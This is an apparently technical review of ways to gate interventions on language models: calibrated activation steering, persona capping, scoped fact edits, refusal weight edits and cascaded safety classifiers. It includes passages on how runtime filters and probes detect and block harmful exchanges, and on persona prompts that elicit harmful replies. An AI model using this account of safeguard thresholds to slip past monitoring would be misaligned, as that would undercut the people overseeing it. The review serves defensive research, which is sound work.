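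The proof in the paper's appendix assumes that each measurement lies between 0 and 1. This is true of accuracy, but the rule applies the margin to a difference between two accuracies. On a single question, that difference is +1 if steering fixes the answer, −1 if it breaks it and 0 otherwise. The range is therefore 2, and since the Hoeffding margin is proportional to the range, the correct margin is 24.7 points. (It falls to 23.5 if the designer guards only against false gains, which is all this decision requires.)

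With the correct range, Hoeffding's inequality gives no guarantee at 12.3 points, because its upper bound on the chance of a false pass is above 100%. The actual chance may still be small, since steering leaves many answers unchanged, which the inequality doesn't account for.

As a less conservative alternative, Hedström and colleagues suggest splitting the calibration data, using one part to choose a threshold and the other to test it. With Hoeffding's inequality and an even split, this is more conservative. Testing a single candidate on 125 examples requires a margin of 29.1 points, because halving the data raises the margin by more than removing the correction for ten candidates lowers it.

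### A paired test needs far fewer examples

Suppose steering fixes 20 of the 250 calibration answers and breaks 2. This is strong evidence that steering helps, but the 7.2-point gain fails both versions of the Hoeffding test. A gain of that size would need more than 2,900 examples to exceed the corrected margin.

An exact sign test measures that evidence by looking only at the 22 answers that changed. If a changed answer were as likely to be a breakage as a fix, the chance of seeing at least 20 fixes would be

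$$\frac{\binom{22}{20} + \binom{22}{21} + \binom{22}{22}}{2^{22}} = \frac{254}{4{,}194{,}304} \approx 0.00006$$

Multiplying by ten to correct for the ten candidates gives about 0.0006, well under the 1% level. The designer could turn steering on with the same nominal protection against a false gain as MERA is designed to give.

The sign test suits interventions that seldom act, because unchanged answers don't count against them. Ten fixes and no breakages would just pass, with a corrected probability of 0.0098, although the gain is only 4 points. Forty fixes and 22 breakages give the same net gain as 20 fixes and 2 breakages, but the corrected probability is about 0.15, so the intervention would stay off.

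Passing the test means only that fixes probably outnumber breakages on this kind of input. The chosen threshold had the highest measured gain of the ten tried, so that figure is probably too high, and the designer needs fresh examples to estimate the true gain.

### Results on five tasks

Hedström and colleagues tested MERA on six small models, the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.2 1B, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 2.5 3B. The five tasks were detecting spam, answering yes-or-no questions about financial headlines, judging the sentiment of financial text, answering high-school questions from MMLU, and answering professional questions from MMLU. They scored each model twice per task, once on its prediction immediately after the prompt and once on the first valid answer in the text it generated.

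Their measure, the Steering Performance Impact (SPI), compares accuracy without steering, $A$, and with it, $\tilde A$:

$$\text{SPI} = \begin{cases} \dfrac{\tilde A - A}{1 - A} & \text{if } \tilde A > A \\[8pt] \dfrac{\tilde A - A}{A} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A positive SPI is the share of the gap to perfect accuracy that steering closes, and a negative SPI is the share of the original accuracy that it loses. A rise from 90% to 95% scores +0.50, while a rise from 10% to 15% scores only +0.06. SPI uses the net change in accuracy, so it equals the recovery rate only if steering turns no correct answers into wrong ones. In the invented example of 100 inputs, the recovery rate is 25% but the SPI is +0.175.

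Of MERA's 60 scores, 24 are positive, 34 are zero and two are −0.01. The highest is +0.87, on spam detection. Steering at a fixed strength was much riskier. It scored −1.00 in several cases when it used the direction from a logistic probe, so the model got wrong every question it had answered correctly before steering. A contrastive vector scored −0.05 for base Llama on the yes-or-no questions, but +0.52 with MERA's formula and calibration.

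The largest gains look less impressive alongside the raw accuracies. The table gives accuracy on the prediction immediately after the prompt, along with the share of each dataset's examples that have the most common answer.

| Task and model | Without steering | With MERA | Most common answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no, Llama base | 34% | 68% | 68% |
| Yes or no, Qwen tuned | 33% | 68% | 68% |
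| Spam, Llama base | 13% | 89% | 86% |
| Spam, Qwen tuned | 11% | 89% | 86% |
| Sentiment, Gemma base | 12% | 55% | 55% |
| Sentiment, Qwen tuned | 7% | 72% | 55% |
| High-school MMLU, Llama tuned | 20% | 46% | 31% |

In the first five rows, the steered model does about as well as one that gives the same answer to every question. On the yes-or-no questions, all six models ended up between 66% and 70%, after starting between 33% and 64%. Steering may have just pushed them towards "no". If so, it corrected many answers by overriding what the model had computed about each headline, and it also made correct "yes" answers wrong. The spam baselines are so far below chance that swapping the two labels would have given 87% and 89% without any steering.

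The steered models in the last two rows can't be giving the same answer every time, because their accuracy is clearly higher than always giving the most common answer would achieve. Measuring accuracy separately for each class would show which gains are real corrections. Hedström and colleagues suggest calibrating on F1 instead of accuracy when one answer is much more common than the others, but they leave this for future work.

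### Did it ever make things worse?

Hedström and colleagues describe MERA's error correction as "non-degrading". The two scores of −0.01 are only weak evidence against this, as each corresponds to one lost answer out of 210. A discrepancy between the main table and the appendix is more serious. In nine of the 60 cases, the main table has a score of exactly zero, but the appendix lists a change in accuracy of at least one point for the same experiment. Six of the nine are gains, the largest 8 points. The other three are losses of 4 points for base Gemma and 2 points for tuned Qwen on the yes-or-no questions, and 1 point for base Qwen on high-school MMLU.

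A possible explanation is that some figures in the appendix come from runs in which steering stayed on after calibration should have switched it off. If so, the losses would show what abstention prevented. If steering was meant to be on, the losses are real degradation, although a loss of 4 points in 250 answers could be chance. The two tables don't show which is right.

One of the gains is also hard to reconcile with the published rule. Tuned Gemma started at 90.0% on the sentiment task, so it couldn't gain 12.3 points even by answering every question correctly. Unless its accuracy was lower on the calibration set, MERA should have abstained, but it scored +0.16 in the main table, or four more right answers out of 250. The experiments may have used a looser margin than the published one. With the corrected margin of 24.7 points, only about half of the 24 gains would be large enough to justify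 steering, assuming gains were similar on the calibration and test sets.

### What the guarantee covers

Even with a valid margin or a paired test, calibration protects average accuracy but not individual answers. For example, steering that fixed 100 of 250 answers and broke 38 others would pass the corrected Hoeffding test, with a net gain of 24.8 percentage points.

The guarantee also assumes that future questions come from the same source as the calibration questions. It covers only the model, task, prompt wording and scoring method used in calibration. A spam filter calibrated on last year's messages has no guarantee for this year's if spammers have changed their methods.

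The guarantee does not cover other tasks, and Hedström and colleagues acknowledge that steering for one task may damage a model's general abilities. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) suggests that such effects are common. Across three models, steering one behaviour significantly changed the other in 33% to 50% of the tested pairs, or roughly 22 to 33 side effects per steered behaviour. Many of these side effects made replies more terse or more elaborate. A designer can avoid most of them by turning MERA on only for the task it was calibrated for. If the model also receives requests for other tasks, this requires another gate to recognise the task.

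### Later tests of MERA

*In-Distribution Steering* (Vogels, Wong and colleagues, 2025) tested a version of MERA on six models with up to 9 billion parameters. This version used the difference between average activations as its direction instead of a probe's weights, and reused a threshold calibrated on spam detection for every other task. On seven sets of questions with single-token answers, it improved most results, but 7 of its 42 SPI scores were negative, the worst being −0.83.

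In open-ended text the damage was sometimes much greater. When the researchers steered models towards answering harmful requests, two of the six models scored −1.00. Llama 3.1 8B's text had a perplexity of 27.5, compared with 5.4 under the researchers' own method. One reply from Gemma 2 2B deteriorated into repetitions of the word "here". On two other open-ended tasks, MERA's text was about as fluent as the other methods' text, and its scores were often as good or better.

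This tests MERA's formula without its main safeguard, because a threshold calibrated on one task does not justify steering on another. Calibrating separately on each task would probably have prevented some of the losses, but not the collapse in open-ended text if the calibration measured only whether a one-word answer was right. Vogels and colleagues attribute the collapse to large shifts that accumulate over many tokens. Their alternative makes the largest shift that keeps the activation within the normal range for the desired behaviour, which protects fluency but means the method no longer does nothing by default. It also had 7 negative scores out of 42. MERA also did worse than DSAS in toxicity tests run by Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues.

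*Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (Liu, 2026) suggests that a direction that predicts errors may not correct them. The study examined medical exam questions that Llama 3.1 8B answered correctly in at least six of ten attempts but sometimes got wrong after long reasoning. A probe distinguished these failures from others with 71.6% accuracy, compared with 66.7% for always guessing the more common kind. But none of 29 ways of steering with fixed directions reliably improved accuracy on 1,273 test questions.

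Steering changed between 38% and 56% of the answers in the three conditions Liu examined in detail, so it was strong enough to matter, but it broke at least as many answers as it fixed. Removing the error direction from the activations fixed 131 answers and broke 177, while removing random directions made almost no difference on average. Liu's explanation is that the error direction overlaps heavily with the one that separates right answers from wrong ones in general, so changing it disturbs the reasoning itself. The probe's confidence about a question was unrelated to whether steering helped (a correlation of −0.002).

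Most of these experiments used fixed shifts, so they don't test MERA's formula directly. The nearest equivalent, a version gated by a probe, did not significantly improve accuracy on 300 questions. A small neural network trained to make the correction did better, correcting 140 answers and breaking 104, a gain of 2.8 points. MERA's calibration would have rejected all of these interventions, which is a good reason to include it. Liu found that a probe that predicts correctness was more useful for withholding the answers most likely to be wrong. Withholding 40% of answers raised accuracy on the rest by 5.5 points, to 72.3%.

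### Capping activations at a normal value

Activation capping uses the same geometry as MERA to keep a chat model in character. A model trained to act as a helpful assistant can drift into other personas during a conversation, and some of those personas encourage delusions or comply with harmful requests. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, had three models play up to 275 roles, from consultants to ghosts, and averaged their activations. Subtracting the average for role-play from the average for ordinary assistant replies gives a direction $v$, the Assistant Axis. At each capped layer, the intervention then computes

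$$h' = h - v \cdot \min(h \cdot v - \tau,\; 0)$$

If $v$ has length 1, this keeps the activation's position on the axis at or above $\tau$. With $\tau = 5$, an activation at 6 stays where it is and one at 3 moves up to 5. MERA similarly keeps predicted error at or below a threshold, but it sets that threshold by the effect on correct answers, whereas capping sets it from the distribution of the activations.

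Lu and colleagues tried several percentiles of that distribution and several ranges of layers. The best trade-off came from the 25th percentile, applied to 8 of the 64 layers in Qwen 3 32B and 16 of the 80 in Llama 3.3 70B. On 1,100 prompts that use a persona to elicit harmful replies, capping reduced harmful replies by nearly 60%. Performance held steady on four benchmarks covering instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence.

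These figures probably overstate how well the method works somewhat, because the researchers used the same tests to choose its settings. Capping is also likely to act on legitimate creative writing, because requests to write in a particular author's voice were among the messages that moved models furthest from the assistant end of the axis. None of the four benchmarks was chosen to test this risk.

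In replayed conversations, capping often had the effects a designer would want. One user's family was worried about them. Without capping, Qwen told the user they were "touching the edges of something real", but with capping it hedged and nudged them towards healthier behaviour. Capping didn't stop role-play altogether. When prompted to act as a broker of inside information, the capped model still took the part but refused the harmful requests or suggested legal alternatives.

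Anthropic's *assistant axis* page calls capping a "light-touch intervention" based on the normal range of activations, but the chosen floor is close to the average position of an ordinary reply. If ordinary replies are spread evenly around that average, capping alters about half of them. Because capping acts on every token at several layers, the share of replies it leaves completely unchanged could be much smaller than half. A designer who wants capping to do nothing by default should set the floor near the bottom of the range for ordinary replies, although capping will then prevent less harm.

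The floor can also be wrong for whole groups of users. In *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026) measured where Qwen 3 32B's ordinary replies in 31 languages fall on the axis, relative to the floor calibrated in English. Only the English average was above the floor. Capping would therefore change a typical reply in each of the other 30 languages, and it would move replies furthest in languages with little text on the web. They didn't test how capping changes the replies, so the practical harm is unknown. Their result shows that a rule that rarely acts on its calibration data can act almost constantly on other inputs. They suggest calibrating a separate floor for each language.

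A simpler restriction is to apply capping only to the tokens the model writes. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) tested this on one conversation with Qwen 3 32B, and it was enough to keep the model near the assistant end of the axis. While the model was reading the user's messages, its position on the axis hardly depended on whether capping was on, and seemed to reflect the user's character rather than its own. Lu and colleagues cap those tokens too, which may therefore distort the model's representation of the user.

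## Model edits that apply only within a set scope

Steering suits broad behaviours such as refusing or staying in character. Designers more often use a model edit to correct a single fact, such as the name of a prime minister. The edit should change answers only within its scope. For edits, the baseline is the unedited model.

### Why a changed weight acts on every input

A layer multiplies each incoming activation $x$ by a matrix of weights $W$. If an edit adds $\Delta W$ to that matrix, the layer's output changes by $\Delta W x$, whatever the input was about. ROME, an early editor, makes a change that in outline has the form $\Delta W = u k^{\top}$, where $k$ represents the edited prompt and $u$ the new answer. The output then shifts by

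$$\Delta W x = (k \cdot x)\,u$$

which is zero only if $x$ is at right angles to $k$. Suppose $k \cdot x$ is 1 for the edited prompt and 0.05 for an unrelated one. One edit hardly affects the unrelated prompt. But after 1,000 edits of the same size in random directions, the shifts add up to about $\sqrt{1000} \times 0.05$, or 1.6 times a full edit.

Researchers usually score editors on three measures:

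- Edit success, also called reliability, is the share of edited questions that get the new answer.
- Generalisation is the share of rewordings that get the new answer.
- Locality is the share of out-of-scope inputs whose output stays the same.

A model with no edits has perfect locality and no edit success, so locality alone is a poor measure of an editor, just as the abstention rate alone is a poor measure of a gate.

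*HoReN* (Fang, Xie and Ran, 2026) applied edits one at a time to Llama 3.1 8B, using ZsRE, a benchmark of short factual questions. After 100 edits, ROME's locality was 0.01 and its edit success was 0.04, so it had damaged its own edits as well as the model's other knowledge. A later method, AlphaEdit, removes the part of each change that would affect a sample of knowledge to be preserved. Its locality was 0.88 after 100 edits and 0.74 after 1,000. By 10,000 edits, the geometric mean of its three scores had dropped to 0.08.

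### A memory of edits and a scope classifier

One way to avoid this damage is to leave the weights unchanged and add a gate that detects when an edit applies. Mitchell, Lin and colleagues (2022) did this with SERAC in *Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale*. SERAC stores each edit as text, such as a question about a warship's class and the new answer. A scope classifier then estimates the probability that a new input falls within the scope of each stored edit. If the highest estimate is below 0.5, the base model answers as usual. Otherwise, a separate small model generates the answer from the input and the best-matching edit.

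The classifier learns from pairs of edits and inputs, some in scope and some not. The difficult out-of-scope inputs are near misses, which resemble in-scope inputs but have a different right answer. If the edit is about USS Lawrence, a question about the class of USS Sumner is a near miss. On question answering, the classifier left 99.6% of easy out-of-scope inputs and 96.7% of near misses alone. On a fact-checking task, those figures were 99.3% and 70.6%, so it applied an edit to almost three in ten near misses.

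When SERAC applies an edit to a question outside its scope, the answer is usually wrong, because the small model has little information beyond the edit itself. It answered only 4.2% of near-miss questions correctly. The classifier was the main weakness, since it recognised only 85.5% of difficult in-scope questions as in scope, while the small model answered 98.7% of them correctly.

The classifier that needs less computation converts the edit and the input into two separate lists of numbers and compares them, which can blur details such as the difference between 105,000 and 111,000 deaths. With a classifier that needs more computation but reads both texts together, 7.4% of out-of-scope fact-checking answers changed, down from 24.7%.

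### A codebook of keys and radii

SERAC needs a dataset of example edits to train its classifier. Hartvigsen, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues (2022), in *Aging with GRACE*, describe an editor that needs only the edits themselves. GRACE attaches a codebook to one layer of the model. Each entry has a key $k_i$, which is the activation that entered the layer when the model made the error, a value $v_i$, trained to produce the right answer, and a radius $\epsilon_i$. For a new activation $h$, GRACE finds the nearest key $k_{i^*}$ and computes

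$$h' = \begin{cases} v_{i^*} & \text{if } \|h - k_{i^*}\| < \epsilon_{i^*} \\ f(h) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $f$ is the original layer. Outside the radius, the layer runs exactly as before. In a model that generates text, GRACE replaces the activation only at the last token of the prompt.

GRACE adjusts the radii as edits arrive. If a new edit is far from every key, GRACE adds an entry with the initial radius $\epsilon_{\text{init}}$. If the edit is near a key with the same answer, GRACE enlarges that key's radius to cover it. If the nearby key has a different answer, GRACE adds an entry and sets both radii to half the distance between the two keys.

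As printed, the GRACE algorithm sets a key's radius to half its distance from a conflicting edit, even if the old radius was smaller. With $\epsilon_{\text{init}} = 5.5$, a conflicting edit at distance 6 from a key of radius 1 would enlarge the key's radius to 3. Anyone implementing GRACE should prevent this, because otherwise a step meant to shrink an edit's scope can widen it.

In the original experiments, 1,000 edits lowered a small question-answering model's F1 score, which here measures word overlap with the right answer, from 0.72 to 0.69 on its original test questions. The model scored 0.96 on the edits. The codebook needed only 137 keys because many edits shared an answer. It made a model about 1.3 times slower, but a designer can inspect the codebook and remove individual edits.

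### One key and two prompts

Suppose a designer edits the answer to "The twin city of Pittsburgh is", and the key is (10, 10). The rewording "Pittsburgh is a twin city of" gives the activation (10, 4), which is 6 from the key. A prompt about the twin city of Portsmouth gives (13, 14), which is 5 from the key. The prompts come from *Resolving Lexical Bias in Model Editing* (Rizwan, Rosati and colleagues, 2024), but the numbers are invented.

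| Radius | Rewording (distance 6) | Portsmouth prompt (distance 5) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Old answer | Unchanged |
| 5.5 | Old answer | Pittsburgh's new answer |
| 7 | Pittsburgh's new answer | Pittsburgh's new answer |

No radius gets both prompts right, because the unrelated prompt about Portsmouth is closer to the key than the rewording is. A radius of 4 leaves the answer for Portsmouth unchanged but misses the rewording, while a radius of 7 covers the rewording but gives Portsmouth the wrong twin city. At 5.5, Portsmouth is just inside the radius and the rewording is just outside, so the edit fails on both.

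GRACE's updates don't solve this. Suppose the initial radius is 5.5 and the designer adds the rewording as a second edit. Because it has the same answer as the existing key, the published algorithm adds another 5.5 to the radius. The radius is now 11, which covers Portsmouth. If someone then reports the Portsmouth error and the designer adds the right answer for Portsmouth, GRACE splits the two keys and sets both radii to 2.5. The rewording, at distance 6, is outside the radius again, so the model returns to its old answer for Pittsburgh.

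Rizwan and colleagues found that this arrangement is common in real models. Activations depend heavily on which words a prompt contains, so a prompt that uses the same words about another city is often closer to the original prompt than a true rewording is. They also report that GRACE lost edits as it shrank overlapping radii, and that 300 edits on one benchmark required 1,682 codebook entries.

PENME changes the distances by training a small network to map activations into a new space, where rewordings lie near their edit and near misses lie far away. Each edit's radius is the largest distance to any of its training rewordings, plus a small allowance because new rewordings tend to lie further from the edit than those in training. New near misses also tend to lie closer than those in training, so a radius that separates the training examples can still fail in use.

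### Routing to a second set of weights

Two editors from 2023 and 2024 keep a gate like GRACE's but store edits as weights, in the hope that weights generalise better than a single stored activation. *MELO* (2023) groups similar keys into clusters, each with a radius, and uses the key nearest the input to select a small set of additional weights called a LoRA block. If the input falls outside the nearest cluster's radius, MELO loads a block of zeros, so the model runs on its original weights.

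Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *WISE*, copy one of the model's weight matrices $W$ and write all edits into the copy $W'$. For each input, the gate computes

$$s(x) = \|a(x)\,(W' - W)\|$$

where $a(x)$ is the activation entering the matrix. This is the size of the shift that the edits would cause in the layer's output. If $s(x)$ exceeds a threshold, the layer uses $W'$, and otherwise it uses $W$. In effect, WISE removes the small shifts that an ordinary weight edit causes on unrelated inputs. Training helps by pushing $s(x)$ up for edited prompts and down for a sample of irrelevant ones.

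The threshold is the lowest score of any edited prompt, so that every edit stays in scope. A single edit with an unusually low score lowers the threshold for all the others, which lets more prompts through the gate. This may do less harm than in SERAC, because $W'$ began as a copy of $W$ and keeps much of the model's original knowledge.

After 1,000 ZsRE edits to Llama 2 7B, WISE had an edit success of 0.77, generalisation of 0.72 and locality of 1.00. GRACE scored 0.93, 0.08 and 1.00 on the same measures. Wang and colleagues concluded that WISE had overcome the trade-off among the three, but when Fang and colleagues later edited Qwen 2.5 7B, WISE's locality fell from 1.00 after 100 edits to 0.60 after 1,000, and its edit success fell from 0.90 to 0.63.

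### What has replaced them

More recent editors mostly keep the frozen model and change how the gate recognises an edit. *MEMOIR* (Wang, Dimitriadis and colleagues, 2025) gives each prompt a fingerprint, which is the set of positions of the 4,096 largest of the 14,336 numbers in an activation. A fixed shuffle maps these positions to columns of an extra weight matrix, and the edit changes only those columns. For a new prompt, the gate finds the stored fingerprint with the greatest overlap. If the overlap reaches a threshold, MEMOIR uses that edit's columns; otherwise it switches off the extra matrix. Two random fingerprints would share about 29% of their entries, so the threshold has to be well above that.

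After 1,000 edits to Llama 3 8B, MEMOIR scored 0.94 for edit success, 0.85 for generalisation and 1.00 for locality. Removing the matching step that gates its edits left edit success at 0.94 but lowered generalisation to 0.77 and locality to 0.68. After 15,000 edits, the full system still scored 0.87, 0.78 and 0.98 on the same measures, while WISE scored 0.43, 0.41 and 1.00.

Fang and colleagues' HoReN uses GRACE's codebook but compares activations by direction instead of distance. Before matching, it moves the new activation $q$ partway towards a weighted average of the keys, with most of the weight on the keys most similar to $q$. A rewording that resembles one key should move towards that key, while an unrelated prompt that resembles no key in particular should hardly move. HoReN takes only one such step because Fang and colleagues prove that repeating it indefinitely draws every prompt,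 including unrelated ones, towards the stored keys.

On Llama 3.1 8B, all three of HoReN's scores stayed above 0.89 through 50,000 ZsRE edits. The method may still struggle with near misses. In the Pittsburgh example, the Portsmouth activation has a cosine similarity of 0.999 with the key, while the rewording has only 0.92, so comparing directions ranks the near miss above the rewording. The step towards the keys would also move a near miss closer, because the near miss closely resembles one key.

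Scores from different papers are hard to compare, so comparisons within one paper are safer. After 1,000 ZsRE edits to Llama 3 8B, for example, GRACE's generalisation score is 0.37 in *MEMOIR* and 0.02 in *HoReN*, though both papers find that GRACE rarely recognises rewordings.

### Free-running answers and many edits

Most research on model editing has scored edits leniently. The tester supplies the right answer's earlier tokens while the model predicts each next one, so an early mistake can't lead to others, and the test stops at the length of the right answer. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) instead tested edited models as they are ordinarily used. They put a task instruction before the question, let the model write until it stopped on its own, and had another model judge the answer. They also built QAEdit, which has 19,249 questions from three widely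 used question-answering benchmarks. When making one edit at a time, six editing methods averaged 38.5% success on questions that Llama 2 7B had originally got wrong, compared with about 96% in earlier reports.

They then applied 1,000 QAEdit edits in sequence. The table gives edit success followed by locality, both as percentages under the realistic scoring.

| Editor | Llama 2 7B | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B |
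|---|---|---|---|
| GRACE | 1.5 / 100 | 1.8 / 100 | 2.2 / 100 |
| WISE | 19.5 / 18.4 | 6.0 / 0.3 | 7.2 / 10.4 |
| Fine-tuning (FT-M) | 53.1 / 7.2 | 45.4 / 20.4 | 22.9 / 0.4 |

GRACE's perfect locality is worth little here, because an unedited model would have done almost as well. Fine-tuning made far more edits succeed but changed most unrelated answers.

Further tests of single edits on Llama 3 8B suggest two reasons for GRACE's failure. Without a task instruction, and with the output cut at the length of the right answer, GRACE succeeded 99.2% of the time. Letting the model continue until it stopped reduced this to 30.1%, because it often repeated the answer or added something irrelevant or false. Users might not mind the repetition, so 30.1% may understate GRACE's performance. Adding the instruction reduced success to 0.3% even with the output cut short, probably because the instruction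 moved the activation outside the radius and the gate never opened.

The first problem requires a better edit, such as one trained to end the answer cleanly, while the second requires a gate that still works when the prompt changes. The first problem affected WISE more. With the instruction, its success rate was 48.2% when the output was cut short and 10.8% when it wasn't.

These tests predate MEMOIR and HoReN. A designer considering either should repeat them with the prompt format and answer length of the intended application.

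### Whether locality tests include near misses

A scope rule is most likely to err on prompts that resemble the edit but fall outside its scope, and many locality tests contain no such prompts. ZsRE takes its locality prompts from a separate collection of users' questions, and QAEdit reuses them. For an edit about whom Grete Stern married, the locality prompt asks when London's clock tower was built. A gate could pass that test even if its radius covered every question about anyone's marriage.

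Even when a test includes some near misses, a high average score can hide frequent errors on them. Suppose 2% of the inputs in a locality test were near misses. At its measured accuracies, SERAC's fact-checking classifier would leave 98.7% of all inputs alone but wrongly apply an edit to 29% of the near misses.

Some benchmarks are more demanding. CounterFact uses locality prompts that are similar to the edit in wording and meaning. *Editing Large Language Models with Geometry-Aware Regularization* (2026) compared editors after 2,000 edits on CounterFact and ZsRE, and found that GRACE had the best locality of the existing methods but generalised poorly to rewordings. This matches what happens with a small radius in the Pittsburgh example. Fang and colleagues also report gains for HoReN on WikiBigEdit, which uses questions that share subjects and relations with the edited facts. *Latent Knowledge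 Scalpel* (2025) uses a language model to write questions about the edited entity that fall outside the edit's scope.

Negation is another good test because it reverses a question's meaning while changing few words. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) found that editors that change weights often produced the edited answer to a negated question too, which suggests they had learned a shortcut from the wording. A gate based on distance between activations could easily make the same mistake.

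General benchmarks are a poor substitute for tests designed to measure locality. According to *Is Fine-Tuning an Effective Solution?* (2025), most edited models scored about the same as the unedited one on locality questions drawn from MMLU, while a purpose-built locality set showed clear differences between editors. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) compares next-token probabilities before and after editing, which can also detect changes too small to alter the answer. This comparison is most useful for weight edits, since a closed gate leaves those probabilities exactly the same.

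Near misses also matter in training. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Evidence Misgrounding in Multimodal Knowledge Editing* (2026) trains its editor's scope classifier using each dataset's own locality examples as the out-of-scope cases. If those examples are all unrelated to the edits, the classifier can separate them without learning where the scope ends.

### Selective weight edits without a gate

Some weight edits aim to be selective without a run-time rule. In *C-Δθ Circuit Restricted Weight Arithmetic for Selective Refusal*, Kasliwal, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) tried to make a model refuse one category of harmful request, such as help with crime. They ran the model on harmful prompts followed by the opening of either a refusal or a compliant reply. From the differences, they estimated how much each output channel of certain layers contributed to refusing. They call the highest-scoring channels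 a circuit, which contains under 5% of the model's weights.

They then fine-tuned two copies of the model on the harmful prompts, one to refuse ($\theta^+$) and one to comply ($\theta^-$), allowing only the circuit's weights to change. The edited model is

$$\theta' = \theta_0 + \alpha\,(\theta^+ - \theta^-)$$

where $\theta_0$ is the original model and $\alpha$ sets the strength. The result runs like any other model, with no gate to slow it down or maintain. But restricting which weights change doesn't restrict which inputs they affect. The edit is selective only if $\Delta W x$ is large for harmful prompts and small for harmless ones.

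The table gives refusal rates for the crime category on Llama 3.1 8B.

| Method | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 1.2% | 42.2% |
| Steering, always on | 25.0% | 84.6% |
| Steering with a gate (CAST) | 1.8% | 81.8% |
| Weight edit without the circuit restriction | 15.4% | 86.0% |
| Circuit-restricted edit | 2.6% | 83.6% |

Here the circuit-restricted edit did about as well as the gated steering vector. Across six models and five categories, the edited models refused between 0.6% and 12.8% of harmless requests, while CAST's gate sometimes failed badly. For example, a small Llama model with CAST refused 48.6% of harmless requests in the crime category, the same rate as with steering always on.

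The evidence that the choice of circuit causes the selectivity is mixed. For sexual content, Llama 3.1 8B refused about 64% of harmful requests with either the circuit-restricted edit or the unrestricted one, but it refused more harmless requests with the restricted edit (7.2% against 3.8%). As a control, Kasliwal and colleagues edited the lowest-scoring channels instead. This increased refusals of harmful requests much less than the circuit edit did on Llama, but worked nearly as well on Gemma 3 4B in some categories. For hate speech, Gemma refused 87.0% of harmful requests and 0.6% of harmless ones with the control edit, compared with 91.0% and 1.2% with the circuit edit. Each result comes from a single training run, so small differences may be chance.

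The edits also affect requests outside their target category. After the crime edit, Llama 3.1 8B refused 100% of test requests in a group centred on legal advice, up from 65%, and 97.5% in a group centred on sexual content, up from 67.5%. Kasliwal and colleagues see this as useful transfer between related categories, whose circuits overlap heavily. But for an operator who wants to block only crime, the edit acts outside its scope.

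The edit for sexual content also affected unrelated abilities. It left Llama's MMLU accuracy within a point of the original but lowered its score on an instruction-following test from 73.9% to 65.4%. If a gate had caused that loss, the designer could raise its threshold to recover the original model's answers on those prompts. With a weight edit, the designer can only train a new edit or reduce $\alpha$, which also weakens the edit on harmful requests.

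## Runtime filters and the cost of a wrong block

Unlike steering and editing, a runtime filter acts only on text, and by default it lets the exchange pass. It blocks an exchange by withholding the request from the model or stopping the reply. A correct block prevents a harmful answer, but a wrong one counts as a disruption because it takes a good answer away from a legitimate user.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes filters that Anthropic built for its Claude models. A language model generates example exchanges for each entry in a "constitution", a written list of permitted and restricted kinds of content, and the researchers train two classifiers on these examples. One checks the user's input, and the other checks the reply as the model writes it. After each token, the second classifier estimates how likely the complete reply is to be harmful, and it stops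 the reply if the estimate passes a threshold.

The permitted entries, such as explaining high-school chemistry, are essential for limiting wrong blocks. An early prototype that put safety first refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. The researchers then expanded the list of harmless content, recalibrated the thresholds and varied the training data more. A later version covering the same subjects refused about 1.74%.

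To choose thresholds, they first set three limits on wrong blocks. Under the strictest, the filter could add at most 0.5 points of wrong refusals on multi-turn conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. They then chose the thresholds that caught the most harmful exchanges while meeting all three limits. Lee and colleagues tuned their steering gate using F1, which sets no such limit.

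### A second look before a block

A filter with one classifier has to block or pass each exchange after a single check. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor with two stages, known as a cascade. The first stage uses little computation and checks every exchange, most of which pass. A second classifier, which uses more computation, checks only the exchanges that look suspicious, and the system blocks an exchange only after this second check. Flagging an exchange at the first stage therefore adds some computation but doesn't by itself block an answer, so the designer can set the first threshold low.

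In an intermediate version, each stage was a separate language model, and the first cost about a third as much to run as the larger second one. About 10% of traffic reached the second stage. The cascade therefore cost about 43% as much as running the second model on all traffic (0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43), and the first stage accounted for about 77% of the cascade's cost.

The final version replaces the small language model with a linear probe on the guarded model's activations. For a model the size of Gemma 3 27B, the probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, so compute use fell to roughly 0.055, an eighth of the intermediate version's. The whole system flagged 0.05% of traffic, so about 109 of every 110 escalated exchanges passed the second check.

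The second classifier doesn't decide alone. The final score combines the two stages' log-odds of harm:

$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}$$

Suppose the system blocks when the final score is above zero. If the probe gives +2 and the classifier −4, the score is −0.7 and the exchange passes. If they give +3 and −3, the score is +0.3 and the system blocks, although the classifier, which uses more compute, rates the exchange as harmless. Cunningham and colleagues combine the scores because the probe's errors and the classifier's are more independent of each other than those of two external classifiers. In tests at a fixed refusal rate, the combination missed fewer harmful replies than either alone.

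A cascade can't block anything its first stage lets through. If the probe escalates 95% of harmful exchanges and the second stage blocks 95% of those, the system blocks about 90% overall. The researchers therefore set the intermediate version's first threshold to flag the vast majority of known harmful examples.

The first stage can also screen by topic. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI has used a fast classifier to check whether content relates to biology before running one that needs more compute. Unlike a question about the French Revolution, a question about cell division would then go to the second classifier, but the student asking it would notice nothing unless that classifier wrongly flagged it.

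### Smoothing out a spurious reading

A single score above the threshold is enough to stop a reply, so one misfire could block a harmless answer. Cunningham and colleagues reduce this risk by averaging the probe's scores over 16 consecutive tokens during training. In use, they replace the 16-token window with a running average, which needs only one stored number:

$$s_t = (1-\beta)\,s_{t-1} + \beta\,z_t$$

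Here $z_t$ is the newest raw score and $\beta$ its weight.

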